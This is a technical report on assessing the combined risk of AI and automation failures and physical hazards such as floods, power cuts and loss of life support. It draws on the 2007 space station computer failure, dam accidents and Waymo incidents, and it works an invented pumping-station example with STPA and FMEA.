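# AI systems in hazardous places: assessing the risk that an AI failure coincides with a flood, a power cut or a loss of life support

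## How an AI failure and a physical hazard combine

AI systems monitor or control a growing range of physical equipment, including pumps, floodgates, vehicles, power networks and the air supply of closed spaces. People depend on this equipment most in dangerous conditions, which can also disable it. Coupled risk is the risk of harm from an AI failure and a physical hazard together, where each can change the likelihood or effect of the other. For example, a flood-pump controller that fails on a dry day needs only a repair, but the same failure during a flood may kill people, and the flood may have caused it.

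A *learned system* is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data, whereas *conventional automation* follows rules that people wrote. Publications draw this distinction less strictly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for operators of critical infrastructure. It counts even ladder logic (the rule-based programming of industrial controllers) among AI techniques, although most of its advice is about machine learning. The distinction matters here because many of the best-documented accidents involve conventional automation. They provide a good deal of evidence about water, wiring and backups, but much less about how often a learned system fails.

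### The space station computers, June 2007

In June 2007 the International Space Station lost all six control computers of its Russian segment. They were conventional automation, arranged in two sets of three. One set, the terminal computer, fired the Russian thrusters that turn the station. The other, the central computer, ran the Elektron oxygen generator and the Vozdukh carbon dioxide removal system. Any one machine could do the work of its set, so in theory each set could lose two and keep working (Harwood, 2007, *Station computers brought to life after impromptu repair*).

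The terminal computer crashed while astronauts from the shuttle Atlantis were installing a new solar truss. An automatic procedure tried to restart both sets of computers and failed, and by 13 June all six machines were down. The oxygen generator stopped. American gyroscopes held the station's orientation, with Atlantis's thrusters in reserve, but SpaceNews reported that managers expected the gyroscopes to saturate (reach the limit of the rotation they can absorb) once the shuttle left. *ISS Contingency Attitude Control Recovery Method for Loss of Automatic Thruster Control* (Bedrossian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2008) confirms that the station could not have regained control of its orientation after undocking without automatic thrusters. As a fallback, the team working on the problem planned to slow the rotation by hand with the thrusters of the docked Russian craft, then turn the station by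 a manoeuvre that uses no propellant.

The crew never needed it. On 15 June the cosmonauts Fyodor Yurchikhin and Oleg Kotov used jumper cables to bypass a protective power switch, and four of the six computers started. The next day they did the same for the other two, which engineers had written off as hardware failures, and both booted normally (Harwood, 2007, *Two more space station computers revived*). The station proved able to hold its own orientation on 18 June, and the shuttle left on the 19th (NASA, *STS-117*).

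At that point nobody knew what had gone wrong. Engineers on both sides reasonably suspected the truss because the crew had attached it about a minute before the failure, as a NASA official explained in Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008). In the days after the repair, they turned their attention to the electrically charged gas through which the station flies. They did not turn to odd readings in some cables and corrosion in an electronics box until July, according to *Engineers Close in on Source of ISS Computer Crash*.

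IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), published in October, gives the fullest account, based on internal NASA reports. A dehumidifier near the computers had been malfunctioning. It frequently switched on and off, releasing surges of water vapour, and a stream of cold air from it at times chilled the computer cables below the dew point. Water condensed on the connector of a power-monitoring device and corroded the pins, and one wire short-circuited. That wire belonged to a "power off" line that ran to all three supposedly redundant processing units and was designed to protect the computers from power surges. The short circuit switched the computers off although there was no surge.

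The jumper cables worked by forcing the line to stay inactive, which also left the computers exposed to any real surge. In August the crew replaced the old units and found drops of water and mould behind one of them. NASA's report said the water "presumably" came from the dehumidifier. IEEE Spectrum counts three computers, while the reports from June count six, and it does not explain how one short reached both sets.

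Opinions on the danger differed. NASA's station manager, Mike Suffredini, said on 15 June that nobody in the agency thought the station was at risk of being lost. Yurchikhin said after landing that without the repair the crew would have had to stop the mission. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a crew in Earth orbit could go home, an option Suffredini mentioned in *NASA: Space Station Computer Crash May Extend Shuttle Mission*, while a crew on the way to Mars could not.

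### The vocabulary, with a cellar and a pump

A house with a damp cellar and an electric pump can illustrate the terms that an assessment needs. A *physical hazard* is a condition of the surroundings that can injure people or damage equipment, such as water rising in the cellar. A *demand* is an occasion on which a protective system has to act, such as a night of heavy rain that lifts the groundwater to the level of the pump. The *probability of failure on demand* is the share of demands on which the system does not act as required. A pump that stays off on one such night in twenty has a probability of failure on demand of 0.05, even if it works every time someone tests it in dry weather.

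Suppose the owner buys a second pump as a *backup*, meaning equipment or a person that takes over when the first system fails. If both pumps are plugged into the same wall socket and water reaches it, both stop. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail through one shared cause. Common-cause failures are a type of *dependent failure*, in which one failure makes another more likely, so multiplying their individual probabilities does not give the probability that both occur. Pumps on separate circuits can still be dependent, because when one stops, the other has to run twice as long and its motor may burn out.

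A *safe state* is a condition people can leave the system in without causing harm, given the hazard then present. "Off" is a safe state for the pump in a drought but not in a storm. The designers of the station's "power off" line in effect treated "off" as safe. It was safe for the electronics, but it left the crew without their oxygen generator.

*Time margin* is the time between a failure and the point at which people come to harm unless someone acts. For the cellar, it might be the hours the water takes to reach a fuse box that someone will touch. One failure can leave different time margins for different systems. When Atlantis launched, the station had enough oxygen to last ten people 56 days. But control of its orientation was secure only while the shuttle stayed, and managers thought they could extend that stay by about a day. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022),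 a NASA study of software failures in spacecraft and elsewhere, links the choice of remedy to the time margin. Engineers can reboot a computer or send up new software in a quiet phase of flight, but there may be no time for either during ascent or re-entry.

A system can fail by stopping, as the station's computers did, or by continuing to run and doing the wrong thing. About 88% of the 24 incidents in Prokop's published list were of the second kind, and a reboot would rarely have fixed them. The incidents came mostly from aerospace, and all involved conventional automation. The list is a collection of notable accidents and close calls, not a random sample, so the percentage should not be used in a calculation for some other system. It is still a good reason to ask how anyone would notice a wrong output. A simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped, but detecting a wrong command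 requires a second judgement about what the right one would have been.

### Which comes first, the hazard or the failure

Cases of coupled risk differ in the order of events, and the order largely settles which protections can help.

Sometimes the hazard causes the failure, as in two aircraft crashes that involved conventional automation. In 2008 a B-2 bomber crashed at Guam after condensation and heavy rain had disabled three of its pressure sensors. The flight computers miscalculated the airspeed and the angle of the wing to the air, and pitched the nose up without any command from the pilots, who ejected. In 2012 a Tu-204 airliner of the Russian carrier Red Wings crashed after landing. Its programmed logic allowed the thrust reversers to open only when both main landing gears were compressed. The aircraft touched down lightly in rain and a crosswind, the right gear did not compress, and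 the reversers stayed shut while the aircraft slid on the wet runway. When the crew commanded maximum reverse thrust, forward thrust increased. Five of the eight crew members died. This kind of failure is harder to foresee because both gears normally compress in calm weather, so the rule could have worked in any number of fair-weather landings.

A hazard can make a learned system fail without damaging any equipment, for example when smoke or flood water pushes camera images or sensor readings outside the range of the training data. CISA lists loss of accuracy on data not represented in the training set as a known risk in industrial plants. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue more broadly that AI handles variation it can represent statistically but struggles with cascading failures that exceed its training assumptions. They base this largely on earlier research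 into crises. Their argument is a reason to test the system under the hazard, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

In other cases the failure and the hazard coincide by chance. In 2007 a squadron of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication on crossing the 180th meridian because of a fault in conventional software that was unrelated to the weather. The sky was clear, and the pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. In thick cloud the same fault might have led to the loss of aircraft. However, failures that seem independent of the hazard are probably often linked to it. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery, also conventional automation, missed an incoming Scud missile because a rounding error in its timekeeping grew for as long as the software ran. The Scud did not cause the error, but a high alert is a reason to leave a battery running, so the error may well have grown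 as the danger did.

The failure can also create the hazard or make it worse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor gave too high a reading, and conventional software responded by pushing the aircraft's nose down. An assessment that began with a list of storms and floods would have missed this danger because it came from the control system itself.

One event can fit more than one of these descriptions. Moisture disabled the station's computers, and their failure stopped the machines that kept the air breathable, so a water hazard started to turn into an air hazard. In a related division, Sharma and Pursiainen sort vulnerabilities by whether they come from outside the system, from inside it, or from outside pressure acting on an inner weakness. It is useful for engineers to treat the created hazard as a separate case because its remedy, limiting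 what the AI can command, is different from keeping water out of a cabinet.

### The basic relation

For a hazard that arrives from outside, the frequency of harm follows from two quantities:

yearly frequency of harm = yearly frequency of the hazard × probability that the AI and its backups all fail, given the hazard

In symbols, with $H$ for the hazard, $A$ for the failure of the AI and $B$ for the failure of every backup:

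$$f_{\text{harm}} = f_H \times P(A \cap B \mid H)$$

The vertical bar means "given", and $A \cap B$ means that both happen. "Fail" includes arriving too late, so a technician who reaches the pump after the time margin has run out counts as a failed backup. The formula also assumes that harm follows whenever everything fails. If people might still escape, the right-hand side needs another factor for the chance of harm.

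The second quantity splits into two:

$$P(A \cap B \mid H) = P(A \mid H) \times P(B \mid A, H)$$

The factor $P(A \mid H)$ is the AI's *conditional failure probability*, the probability that it fails given that the hazard is present. This can be very different from its everyday failure rate. A controller that works perfectly on 364 days of the year but always fails on the one day of flood is available 99.7% of the time, yet its conditional failure probability in a flood is 1. *International Space Station* (2007), a statement from ESA, which supplied the station's computers, reports that they had performed without problems since their delivery in 2000. That record of nearly seven years gave little information about how they would behave once a corroded pin shorted the shared line.

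The other factor, $P(B \mid A, H)$, is the probability that the backups fail when the hazard is present and the AI has already failed. Anyone who replaces it with the backups' ordinary failure rate has assumed independence, usually without saying so. The error can be very large. If each of three computers had one chance in a hundred of failing, multiplication would give one in a million for all three. Add a shared line that fails once in a thousand, and the true figure is about a thousand times higher. (These figures are invented, and a real calculation needs more steps.)

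Where the AI creates the hazard, there is no outside frequency to start from. The calculation then begins with how often the AI fails in the dangerous way, $f_A$, and multiplies by the probability that nothing stops the consequences:

$$f_{\text{harm}} = f_A \times P(B \mid A)$$

A system that can both succumb to a flood and cause one needs both calculations, with care not to count the same event twice.

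### What stands behind the AI

The AI's share of this risk depends on its job. It can advise people, monitor equipment, control equipment, or act as the last protection against harm.

An advising system makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them. CISA gives the example of models in a plant's supervisory software that advise operators. Its table of uses mixes established and potential applications and names no plant, so it documents the kind of use but not a deployment at any particular waterworks, power grid, nuclear station or mine. The operator is meant to be the backup but may depend on the AI. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. $P(B \mid A, H)$ in the relation above therefore rises as years of good advice make operators more reliant on the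 AI.

Monitoring is similar, except that operators also take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. The same table describes models that search plant data for early signs of faulty equipment and alert operators, again without naming a site. Missed alarms are the obvious danger, but false alarms also matter because they distract the people who would have to step in.

On 30 October 2025, a neural network controlled the small research satellite InnoCube, using its reaction wheels to turn it from one orientation to another during a nine-minute pass, as University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) reports. *LeLaR* (2025) states that the team trained the controller entirely in simulation before sending it to the satellite. Further manoeuvres also succeeded. Keeping a spacecraft pointed in the right direction is similar to the task that the station's thruster computers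 could no longer perform when they failed in 2007, but InnoCube carries no crew and this was a test, not routine service. A handful of successes shows that such a controller can work in orbit, but puts only a very loose limit on the probability of failure, and an even looser one when a sensor is damaged. CISA notes that some modern industrial controllers on the ground run small pre-trained models to balance loads or maintain a known safe state.

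That last use is the closest example in CISA's table to an AI serving as the last protection, but the table does not indicate whether there is any other protection if the model fails, and it does not name an installation. It places large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly in business systems, away from the machinery. Secure IoT Office's *CISA and Five Allies Tell You Not to Put LLMs in Safety-Critical* (2026), a second-hand summary, interprets the guidance as a warning against giving such models the leading role in safety-critical decisions.

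An AI system can become the last protection without anyone having chosen that. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow AI to act without human supervision in tasks where people are physically too slow, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, provided that the system's design and safeguards assure safety. They would put people in command during a crisis, while granting that stress and overload degrade human judgement then. Both recommendations are sensible, but they do not resolve what happens when a crisis moves faster than the operators can. The person listed as the backup cannot act in time, so unless an independent device backs up the AI, the AI is the last protection, even if the plant's documents describe it differently.

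## Tracing the connections between the hazard and the AI

An equipment list may not show that water in one cabinet would stop the AI, its backup and the alarm. To find such connections, an engineer can draw up four lists before estimating any probability. The first covers the actions the AI can take and what follows when each goes wrong. The second covers the safe state for each physical hazard, the third the hazards that arrive together, and the fourth what each hazard makes unavailable. The order matters because the engineer can't judge how a power cut affects safety without knowing which actions have to continue during it.

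### A pumping station under a railway

From here on, this report uses an invented pumping station as its example. A road dips under a railway, and rain runs down both slopes into a sump, a pit below the lowest point of the road. Two electric pumps lift the water from the sump into a canal.

A learned controller starts and stops the pumps, using a level sensor in the sump and a rain forecast sent over the mobile network. Its makers trained it on records of past storms to keep the road dry while using little electricity. The backup is a float switch that hangs higher in the sump. When the water lifts the switch, it starts both pumps directly, whatever the controller has commanded. If the water still rises, the controller sends an alarm to a technician on call, who can drive out and start the pumps by hand. The road has no barrier or warning light.

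One electrical cabinet powers the controller, the float switch and the pumps. It stands beside the road near the bottom of the dip, which keeps the cables short.

### What the AI can do, and how it can go wrong

The controller has only three actions. Each can be missing, wrong for the conditions, late, or stopped too soon.

| Action | Missing | Wrong for the conditions | Late | Stopped too soon |
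|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pumps | Water reaches the road | In an empty sump, the pumps run dry and overheat | The road floods before the pumps catch up | Leftover water takes up room that the next downpour needs |
| Stop the pumps | The pumps run dry and overheat | In a storm, the road floods | The pumps wear faster | The pumps switch on and off until a motor burns out |
| Send the alarm | Nobody comes | After many false alarms, the technician stops hurrying | The technician arrives after the water | The call drops, and nobody knows whether the technician heard it |

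An entry is only useful if it includes the conditions. "Stop the pumps" is harmless in dry weather but may kill someone in a cloudburst. The "late" column also determines how low the backup float switch has to hang, because the pumps need enough time after it starts them to stop the water rising before it reaches the road.

*Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, by Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, gives a longer checklist for software: missing or wrong functions, functions that run in the wrong order, results that come at the wrong time, and wrong values. They then trace each failure through the program until it reaches something outside, such as a machine or an operator's screen. They tested this on prototype decision-support software for an underwater robot at an oil and gas installation, without attempting to calculate probabilities. Some programs have a timer that detects a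 late result and substitutes a standard value considered safe, but that value is chosen in advance and may not be safe in every hazard.

### The safe state for each hazard

Engineers often treat "off" as the safe state because it is right for a saw or a press. The station's pumps, like the one in the cellar, have to run in heavy rain. But if a tanker crashes in the underpass and petrol drains into the sump, the pumps have to stop, because their motors could ignite the vapour and they would send fuel into the canal. The safe state of a ventilation fan also depends on the hazard. If it stops in a closed room, the people inside gradually use up the air, but if it runs during a fire, it may push smoke towards them.

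A tanker may well crash because of the rain. Then neither running nor stopping the pumps is safe. Only closing the road would deal with both hazards, and the station has no way to close it. An engineer who checked only the pumps' reliability would have missed this problem.

Each entry should also record how long the state stays safe and what it needs to last. "Pumps running" needs electricity, so it cannot be the safe state in a power cut. "Pumps stopped" needs nothing, but in a storm it is safe only until the sump is full.

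### Hazards that arrive together, and what they take away

The list of hazards for the underpass might start with heavy rain, lightning, a power cut, a full canal, heat and a crash. They should be assessed together because one thunderstorm can bring most of them. One hazard can also cause others. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks and forced the city's rail services to cut back, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It would therefore have disrupted any fallback plan that relied on the mobile network or the trains.

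For each hazard and each likely combination, the engineer then asks what happens to power, cooling, communications, sensors, access and staff. The answers go into a dependency table, which for the pumping station looks like this:

| What it takes | Learned controller | Float switch | Technician | What can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains power | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it, or a generator | Power cut, lightning |
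| A dry cabinet | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it, as the hand switch is inside | Water on the road |
| Working pumps and a clear outlet | Needs them | Needs them | Needs them, or a mobile pump | Debris, a full canal |
| Cooling for electronics | Needs it | No | No | Heat, a broken cabinet fan |
| Mobile network | Needs it for forecasts and alarms | No | Needs it for the alarm | Power cut, too many calls |
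| Level sensor | Needs it | No | Needs it for the alarm | Silt, debris |
| Passable roads | No | No | Needs them | Flooding, fallen trees, traffic jams |
| A free technician | No | No | Needs one | A storm that sets off alarms at many stations |
| A working controller | – | No | Needs it for the alarm | Any of the controller's own needs |

The first three rows contain the common-cause failures, since each lists something that the controller and both backups need. The cabinet is the worst of them because water reaches it only when the pumps have already fallen behind, and then stops the pumps, so the road floods faster. A small shortfall in pumping can therefore become a complete loss.

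The connection in the last row is easier to miss. The technician is there in case the controller fails, but learns of trouble only from an alarm that the controller sends, so if the controller crashes, the technician won't know to come. This connection raises $P(B \mid A, H)$, the backups' failure probability in the basic relation. The float switch is more independent because it needs neither the level sensor nor the network, but it still shares the cabinet. The later calculation covers how much this adds to the risk.

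### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more formal way to find dangerous actions and their causes. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that an accident can happen even when every component works, because the components interact unsafely. STPA analysts therefore study commands and feedback as well as broken parts. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists four steps.

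The analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a driver drowning in the underpass, and the states of the system that could lead there, such as deep water on an open road. In STPA, such a state is called a "hazard", but it includes the condition of the system itself, so the term "dangerous state" avoids confusion with physical hazards such as rain. The analysts also draw the system's boundary. If they leave the road authority outside it, they may never ask who closes the road.

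Next they model the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and what information comes back. In every loop, as *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes, a controller sends control actions to a physical process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to form a process model, its internal picture of the process, and a control algorithm selects the next action based on that model. At the underpass, the controller sends start and stop commands, the pumps change the water level, and the sensor returns a reading. The diagram also includes the technician and the float switch, which forms a second, shorter loop.

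The third step is to identify unsafe control actions, which the software maker Astah defines as control actions that could lead to a hazardous situation in a specific context. An action can be unsafe in four ways. It can be missing when the situation requires it, or present when it does harm. It can come too early, too late or in the wrong order, and it can end too soon or last too long. One entry for the underpass would be "the controller does not run the pumps while rain is filling the sump and the road is open". The table of actions above is a simplified version of this step.

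Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Silt could hold the level sensor at a low reading, so that the controller treats the sump as almost empty. The forecast could stay stuck at the last dry hour. Or the controller could have learned from ordinary storms that waiting saves electricity, and wait during an extreme storm as well. The analysts also ask why a correct command might have no effect, for example because the cabinet has flooded or the outlet is blocked.

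Leveson and Thomas illustrate such a scenario with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft under conventional automation that was lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the ground, but they also gave a signal when the legs unfolded in flight. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. (The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is only the most likely explanation, though the handbook presents it as fact.) The sensors responded to a real vibration and the software followed its rule, but its process model wrongly represented the lander as already on the ground.

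In hand-written software, an engineer can often find the variable that records "landed" and check what sets it. A learned controller may have no such variable, since its representation of the sump can be spread over thousands of numerical weights. STPA can still show which errors in that representation would be dangerous, but engineers need to test the controller to find out whether those errors ever occur.

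### FMEA and the trouble with failure rates

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing every component and the ways each can fail, then works out the effect on the system and, where data exist, adds a failure rate. An FMEA of the pumping station would show that it can tolerate a stuck level sensor because the float switch takes over, a broken float switch because the controller still works, and a burnt-out pump because there is a second one. A careful analyst would also include the cabinet and find that water inside it stops everything. An analyst who copies the cabinet's failure rate from a catalogue, however, might overlook that the catalogue assumes a dry room.

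That FMEA would have no row for the controller that waits too long in order to save electricity, because nothing in the controller has broken. Leveson and Thomas trace this gap to the assumptions behind part-by-part analysis, which works if components operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. The underpass violates at least the last condition, since weak pumps lead to a wet cabinet, which then stops the pumps.

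One of their examples shows how a component's failure rate can mislead. The maker of an airliner's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that cells would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A conventional control system was supposed to clear any smoke by moving valves in the cooling ducts, but a battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. A dependency table with a row for power would have shown that the same battery failure could both cause smoke and disable the protection against it.

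Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends the criticism to AI. FMEA relies on random failures, such as a worn relay, for which engineers can measure an average rate. Software fails systematically, through design faults that remain until someone changes the design. Measuring random failures therefore does not uncover these faults, and Khlaaf argues that machine learning worsens the problem because the models are large and their behaviour is hard to predict. She would keep FMEA for component defects, within a wider assessment that starts from the stated conditions in which the system is allowed to operate.

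Her position paper reports no experiment, but its argument is sound as far as it goes. A failure probability for an AI can still be meaningful, because a design fault produces a failure whenever certain conditions occur, and so as often as they occur. The thrust-reverser logic of the Tu-204 airliner could not wear out, but another light touchdown in a crosswind could have made it fail again. For the pump controller, too, the figure to estimate is the conditional failure probability.

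Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they helped to develop the method, and their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons and refers readers to workshop presentations instead. Thomas acknowledges in later slides that newcomers can get stuck when they write scenarios, and one aim of his revised procedure is to help analysts review whether a set of scenarios is complete. STPA also does not produce probabilities. For the pumping station, it makes sense to use STPA to find the dangerous interactions, and FMEA to check the relays, motors and cables and supply whatever failure rates are available.

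### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo ran about 1,000 driverless taxis. Their driving software, which relies heavily on learned components, treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed. The staff advise the car but do not drive it. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment.

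Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests that created a backlog, and some late answers added to the congestion. The company paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Axios reported that tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars.

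At first, experts told Axios that the cars had probably lost their mobile connection. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, listed this as one of several speculations. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation fits the last of these best. It implies that many requests got through, though it doesn't rule out lost connections in parts of the city. The explanation is the company's own account and doesn't give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of cars that got stuck, so the 7,000 crossings cannot be turned into a failure rate.

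A list of safe states would have shown why the delay mattered. A car that stops and waits does little harm in an empty street, but in a live traffic lane during a blackout it can hold up an ambulance. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard of Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles. Engineers call the state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue a "minimal risk condition", and Smith has campaigned for four years for a minimum standard for what qualifies. He doubts that a car should count as highly automated if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one car could require moving another first.

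The backlog belongs in the "staff" row of a dependency table. It arose because many cars needed the same people at once, which a blackout can cause without injuring anyone at the remote centre or cutting its lines. Waymo writes that the confirmations had worked in smaller outages, so experience alone would not have given much warning. An analyst would have found the problem by assuming that every signal in a district was dark and counting requests from the whole fleet instead of from one car. Waymo's remedy is to send the cars information about outages so that they can cross more decisively. This reduces the staff's work but makes the car's own judgement at a dark junction more important. The number of staff needed is a design question for later.

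### Taum Sauk, December 2005

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stored energy by pumping water up to a reservoir on a mountain top. The reservoir had no spillway, so only a conventional automated control system kept the pumps from overfilling it. On 14 December 2005, water ran over the wall and the embankment collapsed. About 5.4 million cubic metres of water emptied within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home and caught motorists on a nearby road.

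The controller took the water level from pressure sensors deep in the reservoir. The sensors sat in plastic pipes that nobody had anchored to the concrete, because bolts would have pierced a new waterproof liner. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, an independent panel's report to the federal regulator FERC, concluded that the current from the pumps had pushed the pipes sideways, which pulled the sensors upwards. With less water above them, the sensors gave readings below the true level. On 13 December their readings were about 1.3 metres lower than those from a pressure gauge in the power plant. The sensors still responded to pressure when engineers tested them after the accident, but they had been in the wrong place.

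Before dawn on the 14th, an operator stopped the last pump when the water-level reading was about a metre below the lowest point of the wall, but the water was already over it. Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps automatically on contact with water, but they hung roughly 12 and 20 centimetres above that lowest point, so they could not have acted before the reservoir overflowed. A programming change in December 2004 had also required both probes to be wet for sixty seconds, where originally either one was enough. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) notes that this removed a layer of redundancy. If each probe had, say, one chance in a hundred of failing independently, the change would have raised the chance of the backup failing from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50.

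The panel names Unit 1 in two places and Unit 2 in another as the pump the operator stopped by hand. This could matter because a programming error in September 2005 had disconnected the probes from Unit 2. The panel's reasoning about the probes is also partly circular. In one place it caps its estimate of the peak water level at the height of the upper probe because the probe did not trigger, and in another it says the probe did not trigger because the water did not reach it. But erosion marks and the slowing rise of the water also suggest a peak close to or below the upper probe, and the probes worked in later tests with cold, muddy and icy water. If the upper probe stayed dry, the error in Unit 2's program made no difference, whichever pump was running. Neither problem changes the basic fault, which is that the probes were above the lowest part of the wall.

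The "late" column of the action list would have exposed that fault. The pumps must stop by the time the water reaches the lowest point of the wall, and anyone who wrote down that height next to the height of the probes would have seen the mistake. In the other fault, the pumping itself moved the sensors. The "sensors" row of a dependency table covers this if the analyst asks what holds the sensors in place and what could move them.

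Staff already knew part of this. In late September they climbed onto a vehicle, found the water within ten centimetres of the top of the wall, and corrected the reading by 12 centimetres. In early October they discovered the loose pipes and set the pumps to stop 0.6 metres lower. That margin was less than half the error on 13 December. The analysis has to be repeated when something changes, and a fixed correction is not enough for a sensor that has started to move.

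### Cleveland Dam, October 2020

Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver holds back drinking water above a river popular with anglers. Its spillway gate is a hollow steel drum, 21 metres wide, that floats on water in a chamber underneath. Draining the chamber lowers the drum and lets the lake pour over it. On 1 October 2020 the gate came down unexpectedly during maintenance. The flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres per second and the river rose from 1.8 to 4 metres, according to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, which the owner's staff reviewed. The water swept away at least five people, and a father and son died.

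The gate had a conventional automatic control system. Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Updates*, the owner's official account, identifies "human error related to programming" of that system as the clearest contributing factor, but does not explain what the error was. Someone may have written a faulty rule into the program or entered a wrong value during the maintenance work, and these errors would need different remedies. Metro Vancouver dismissed three employees, and prosecutors filed no charges.

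Without knowing the error, nobody can say which check would have caught it. But an analyst who lists "lower the gate" as an action and considers when it would be wrong for the conditions can identify the danger to people standing in the river, whatever caused the command. The safe states also conflict. In heavy rain, a lowered gate protects the dam by letting surplus water escape, but lowering it suddenly endangers the anglers. After the accident, Metro Vancouver resolved this conflict by drawing the lake down over several days until the water was below the gate. Staff then lowered the gate fully and planned to leave it down for the winter.

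Even without an analysis, the dam's owner, Metro Vancouver, had reason to know that the gate could open without warning. It had done so in 2001, when the water trapped four fishermen, and again in June 2002, while engineers were commissioning the automatic system that replaced the old mechanical one. After the second release, Metro Vancouver added internal alarms and considered a public warning system, but decided against it because of technical difficulties. CTV News' *Order to improve safety at Cleveland Dam apparently ignored* reported that an earlier order from the workplace safety regulator had included alarms. Metro Vancouver said it had complied with all such orders, and the internal alarms may explain the disagreement. Those alarms did not warn people in the river, who had only minutes to get out. Metro Vancouver installed the first public sirens in 2021, together with an emergency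 override for the gate.

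## Estimating how often the AI fails during the hazard

A dependency table shows the engineer which parts of the pumping station a storm could disable, but not how often the learned controller would fail during a storm. That probability, $P(A \mid H)$, is usually hard to obtain. The supplier may provide a failure rate from ordinary operation, but the engineer has good reasons to expect a higher rate in a storm.

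### Why the everyday failure rate does not carry over

Any measured failure rate depends on the mix of cases tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but neither applies to Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs and the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time.

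For a pump controller, storms take the place of the dogs:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \text{no } H)\,P(\text{no } H)$$

If storms come on 1% of days, the first term barely affects the total, so a controller that fails only in floods can look almost perfect over a year.

The failure rate is also likely to be higher in storms than on quiet days. A storm that comes once in twenty years appears about once in a twenty-year training record. Training typically adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and a large error in one storm has little effect on an average over thousands of quiet days. The storm also degrades the controller's inputs. Silt makes the level sensor read low, the mobile network fails to deliver the forecast, and the controller has to act on a combination of inputs that may never have occurred in training.

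The problem is worse when many sites use copies of the same model. Relays in sixty pumping stations wear out at different times, but sixty copies of one model have the same numerical weights, so an input that misleads one copy will mislead every other copy that receives it. In a regional storm, many of them will receive similar inputs at about the same time.

### Waymo and flooded roads, 2026

Waymo's robotaxis, which run largely on learned software, already had a strong everyday record when they encountered a series of floods in 2026. The company provided over half a million trips a week. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

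On 20 April an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

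In STPA terms, the car's process model was roughly right, but its control algorithm chose the wrong action. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it could detect water.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. It covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which are listed in the filing as having the defect because they ran the affected driving systems. They were produced between March 2022 and the day of the accident. The behaviour may therefore have gone unnoticed through years of service, although the filing does not establish when it first appeared, and the field for the cause is blank.

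As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the cars' operating limits on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. In the basic relation, this lowers $f_H$, the frequency with which a car meets the hazard, but does not change $P(A \mid H)$, the probability that the car does the wrong thing once it is there.

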